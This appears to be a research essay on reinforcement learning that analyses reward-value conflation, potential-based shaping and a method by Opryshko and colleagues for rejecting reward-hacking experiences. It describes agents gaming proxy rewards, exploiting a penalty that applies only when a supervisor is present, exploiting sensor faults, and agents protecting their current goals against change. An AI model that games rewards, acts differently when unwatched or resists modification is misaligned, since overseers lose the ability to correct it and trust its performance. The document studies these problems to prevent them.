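Even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous in Marklund and colleagues' environment, which has three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
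|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

They judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, which is the lowest possible average.

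Suppose someone trains the agent on a proxy reward that is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, cycling through the states earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst under the true reward. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

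Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture of reward and value. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

for some positive number c and some number k, which allow for changes of scale and starting point that don't affect which policy is best. Here β is above 0 and at most 1, and V is the value of a state under the best policy, measured by how far future rewards will exceed or fall short of the long-run average. If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. Their rewards differ by 21, but their values are close because the instrumental goal is only one step from the large reward.

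| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy average from staying there | Proxy average from cycling | Best policy by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.19 | Cycle |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Cycle |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stay |
| 1 | 18.63 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stay |

The switch happens at a degree of about 0.06, and the proxy reward of 1 in the first example corresponds to about 0.10. A larger terminal reward makes the problem worse. With M at 1,000 and ε still at 0.01, a degree of about 0.011 is enough to cause the switch.

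Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a degree of 0.10, the proof requires M to be above 900, although 20 was enough in this example.

The failure occurs because, in this environment, the agent can't return to the terminal goal often but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that the player has to climb on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for one minute. It never moves on to longer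 periods, because a cured patient would leave and the proxy rewards would stop.

That work studies a proxy reward that designers learn from human choices, not a value head. An agent that uses accurate values only to choose its next state doesn't get stuck at the instrumental goal, because the terminal goal has a higher value (19.81 versus 18.63). A high estimate for a means is therefore harmless in itself, but the agent behaves differently when it tries to accumulate high estimates.

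An error in a value head can produce the same behaviour for a while. If the head overestimates the value of holding the key at 1.05, an agent that follows the highest estimate will keep the key instead of opening the chest. But each step of waiting gives a training target of only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so continued training lowers the estimate until the agent opens the chest. A real reward for holding the key would keep the estimate high. Holding on to the key is therefore better evidence of a final end if the agent still does it after training in which it could have learned that waiting brings no reward.

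Keeping reward and value separate would address the cause of the problem. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a model of human choice that scores a short stretch of behaviour by the rewards within it plus the value of the state where it stops. Designers can use this model to learn both a reward function and a value function from the same choices.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

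Designers often want to reward progress because an agent may take a very long time to find a distant goal by chance. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a well-known failure in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles near its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and every step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal.

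The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state a number called its potential, Φ, and add to each reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They prove that this addition, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potentials the designer chooses. They also prove that any other kind of added reward could make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment. In the cycling example, a step back now reduces the agent's reward by an extra 3, so a step forward and a step back together reduce it by 2, as they did before the designer added bonuses.

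Shaping also fixes the three-state example. The designer can give the agent a bonus of 2 for reaching the instrumental goal and subtract 2 when it leaves. The agent still loses 1 for each step it stays there and still earns 19 for each full cycle.

The value function works well as a potential, although it worked very badly as a reward. In the key-and-chest task, if each state's potential equals its value and the end state's potential is 0, picking up the key adds 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0, opening the chest adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.90 = 0, and leaving the open chest gives 1 − 1 = 0. The agent loses 0.09 by waiting with the key, because 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.09.

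These are the advantages that PPO uses to train a policy. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others made two observations about using advantages as rewards. An agent rewarded with the exact advantages of the best policy still has the same best policy, but agents did poorly when the learned rewards only approximated those advantages. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such approximations, because the errors may not cancel when the agent goes around a loop.

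Shaping also makes it harder to tell a reward for keys from an overestimate of keys. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action. One receives shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with estimates raised by the potential of each state. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both change their estimates identically. If their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as in most methods, they also choose each action with the same probability.

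For example, give "key held" a potential of 0.05 and every other state 0. One learner gets a reward of 0.045 for picking up the key and loses 0.05 when it moves on. The other starts with estimates that are 0.05 too high for every action it can take while holding the key. No observer could tell them apart by their choices. It would be strange to say that only the first has a final interest in keys, since both have the same best policy as an agent that cares only about chests.

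### Using current estimates to decide what to learn

A designer can also have an agent use its current value estimates to decide which experiences to learn from. The general idea, that an agent should judge a possible change to its goals by the goals it has now, is called current utility optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bill Hibbard and others discussed it in theory in the early 2010s. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned it into a working method for deep reinforcement learning.

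The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns more reward while doing worse at the task its designers intended. It works with agents that store each experience as a transition, which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent trains on random samples of these transitions. It also maintains a reward model R̂, which predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a Q-function, which predicts the return.

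When the agent observes a new transition, the method proceeds as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, store the transition and continue as usual.
2. Otherwise, copy the agent twice. Train one copy on the stored transitions alone and the other on those plus the new one, for the same number of updates.
3. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states and score them with the original agent's estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
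4. Store the new transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If it scores worse, discard the transition and restart the episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

It adds up the rewards that the current model predicts along the way, then uses the Q-function for everything after that.

Suppose the key-and-chest agent has learned the task and then finds a button that gives a reward of 5 while the chest stays shut. The reward model predicted 0, so the method makes its two copies. The copy that learns about the button presses it repeatedly, and the other opens the chest. Opening the chest scores 0.81 by the current estimates, while thirty steps of pressing the button score about 0.03, all from the Q-function at the end. The agent therefore discards the transition.

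If the button works only once and is directly on the way to the chest, both copies open the chest on time and score 0.81, and the agent stores the transition. The reward model then learns that the button gives a reward of 5, so the button becomes part of the standard the agent uses for later decisions.

### Seven tasks with an unintended reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each.

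| Task | Unintended source of reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile that gives +5, which the agent exploits by moving the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut through a forbidden cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
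| Reacher (a robot arm) | A hidden button that gives +50 if the arm stays in one small region for 15 steps |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | A sensor fault that adds reward for hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | A sensor fault that adds reward for running fast with its front end low |

The ordinary learners exploited these rewards. Agents using the new method performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained directly on the intended reward. They also kept improving, and on the three robot tasks they did much better than agents that stopped learning after their initial training. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 didn't interfere with moving the box correctly, the method accepted every transition, so the agents were not simply avoiding unfamiliar rewards. A variant that discarded every surprising reward did worse because it also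 discarded useful experience.

The method needs initial experience without any reward hacking. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues removed the unintended reward and trained the agent there first. For the robots, data from random actions was enough because random movements rarely triggered the faults. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training were enough to prevent hacking in every seed, but without initial training the method did no better than an ordinary learner. Tomato Watering also required a model of the environment whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort.

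Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the score of each copy's policy is within ε of that policy's true expected return under the intended reward, the method rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the three-state example.) The factor is 2 because one policy's score may be too high by ε while the other's is too low by ε. With ε at 0.05, the agent will reject a change that lowers its true return from 0.81 to 0.70, but might accept one that lowers it to 0.75.

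The guarantee gives little assurance that the agent will accept valuable things it has never met. Suppose the designers add a blue chest that gives a reward of 5, and this time they intend the agent to open it. Going to the blue chest would raise the true return from 0.81 to 4.05. If the reward model predicts 0 for it, the score for that policy is wrong by about 4, so the guarantee allows the agent to reject the transition. To the agent, the blue chest looks just like the button. But if the reward model responds to "chest open" whatever the colour, it predicts 1 for the blue chest, and the agent accepts the transition. The features the reward model happens to use therefore determine which new things the agent can come to value.

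### Whether the agent has ends or trusts an old forecast

One could say that this agent has no ends of its own and merely distrusts surprising data. A driver whose speedometer suddenly shows 300 miles an hour will ignore it without being attached to the earlier reading. The agent's reward model began as a prediction of observed reward and keeps learning from the transitions the agent accepts. In their guarantees, Opryshko and colleagues also treat the score as an estimate that can be right or wrong about the intended return.

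Two changes to the key-and-chest task help test this interpretation. Opryshko and colleagues did not run this test, but their algorithm implies the result. Suppose the agent has also learned about a coin that gives a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.45 from the start.

| Change | What the agent does with the new transition | What the agent does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone welds the chest shut | Stores it, because the failed attempt gives the predicted reward of 0 | Learns that the key is useless and takes the coin |
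| The chest opens but no longer gives a reward | Compares the two copies and discards it, because taking the coin scores 0.45 and opening the chest scores 0.81 | Keeps opening the chest |

An ordinary Q-learner would eventually take the coin in both cases. The modified agent stops pursuing the key when it no longer leads to an open chest, but keeps pursuing the chest when it no longer leads to reward. We would expect this from an agent that wants open chests for their own sake and keys only as a means.

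The behaviour is hard to explain as trust in a forecast of observed reward, because no sensible forecaster would still predict 1 after a thousand chests without a reward. The agent might instead be forecasting the intended reward and treating the observed reward as unreliable evidence about it. But that kind of forecaster should also revise its prediction at some point, and the algorithm has no point at which it would, because it considers each transition separately and doesn't count the ones it discards. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimator can "entrench bad preferences".

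However, gradual changes in reward can easily remove the attachment. In the gridworlds, the agent checks a transition only if its reward differs from the prediction by at least 0.05. If the chest's reward fell by 0.04 at a time, with enough training between reductions, the agent would store every transition without a check. Its reward model would follow the reward down to zero, and the agent would switch to the coin. Whether the agent stayed interested in chests would therefore depend on how quickly the reward changed. People's final ends can also change gradually, so the chest could still be an end, but one that depends heavily on a single setting in the algorithm.

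The distinction between key and chest comes from the reward model, which gives the key 0 and the chest 1, not from the value estimates. With the usual gridworld settings of 30 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, the score multiplies the Q-function's estimate by only about 0.21, so it depends mostly on the reward model.

Shorter runs give the Q-function more influence. If a run stopped as soon as the agent had the key, the score would include the key's full value even with the chest welded shut, and the agent might protect the key even though it was useless. Opryshko and colleagues found a related problem in early tests with much shorter runs. A hacking policy that stood still sometimes scored higher than a good policy that had to cross several low-reward states first.

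The reward model can also learn to respond to a sign of reward instead of what earns it. In the safe version of Absent Supervisor, the supervisor was always present, so the data couldn't show whether the penalty depended on the forbidden cell alone or on the cell and the supervisor together. The agents usually treated the cell as bad whether or not the supervisor was present, as the designers intended. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw, the method became less reliable at detecting hacking. As with the light and the chest, the initial training did not determine which features the agent would later protect.

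Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler agent, which kept its initial reward model permanently and accepted every transition. It matched agents trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so an old reward model is often enough without the comparison between copies. In Absent Supervisor, however, its performance collapsed. In one of the ten runs with the Ant robot, the policy exploited errors in the fixed reward model. Like the agent that sits at the instrumental goal, it maximized a number that no longer tracked what the designers wanted. Its predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve, while its performance on the intended task fell sharply.

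### Protection by design and by choice

Turner also predicts that capable agents will choose to protect their values. The trash robot would leave its reward button alone because it could foresee that pressing the button would make it put away less trash in the future. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent a reason to avoid such a change, much as someone who cares about their family might refuse an addictive drug. The prediction depends on the agent understanding its own training, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent has that understanding.

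Opryshko and colleagues' agents also avoid becoming button-pressers, but their designers built in everything that Turner's robot would have to develop for itself. The algorithm predicts the effects of training by training a copy, for 5,000 updates with the usual gridworld settings. It keeps the current estimates fixed for comparison and can prevent the agent from learning from a transition. The network doesn't need to represent its own training or want its goals to stay the same. The results are good evidence that current estimates can serve as a standard for accepting or rejecting changes, but they don't show that ordinary training would lead an agent to use them that way.

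The two kinds of protection also work at different times. Turner's robot refuses to press the button, whereas the method from Opryshko and colleagues doesn't change how an agent explores, so the agent may well press the button and then discard the experience. This would be little help if a single press did lasting damage. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent couldn't move a rock back out of the goal area, so comparing policies from that point always gave a tie, and Opryshko and colleagues had to compare them from the start of the episode instead.

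Looking ahead was essential. A variant of the algorithm that compared the agent's policy before and after each single training update did not reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changed only once the Q-function had begun to rate the new behaviour higher, and by then the reward model did too. An agent that checks only its latest estimates can therefore approve every small step toward a goal that it would have rejected at the start.

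Nothing checks an ordinary value head's new estimates against an earlier standard. If the key-and-chest agent presses the button by chance and training continues, its estimate for pressing the button rises toward 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, the return from pressing it forever, so the agent soon leaves the chest shut.
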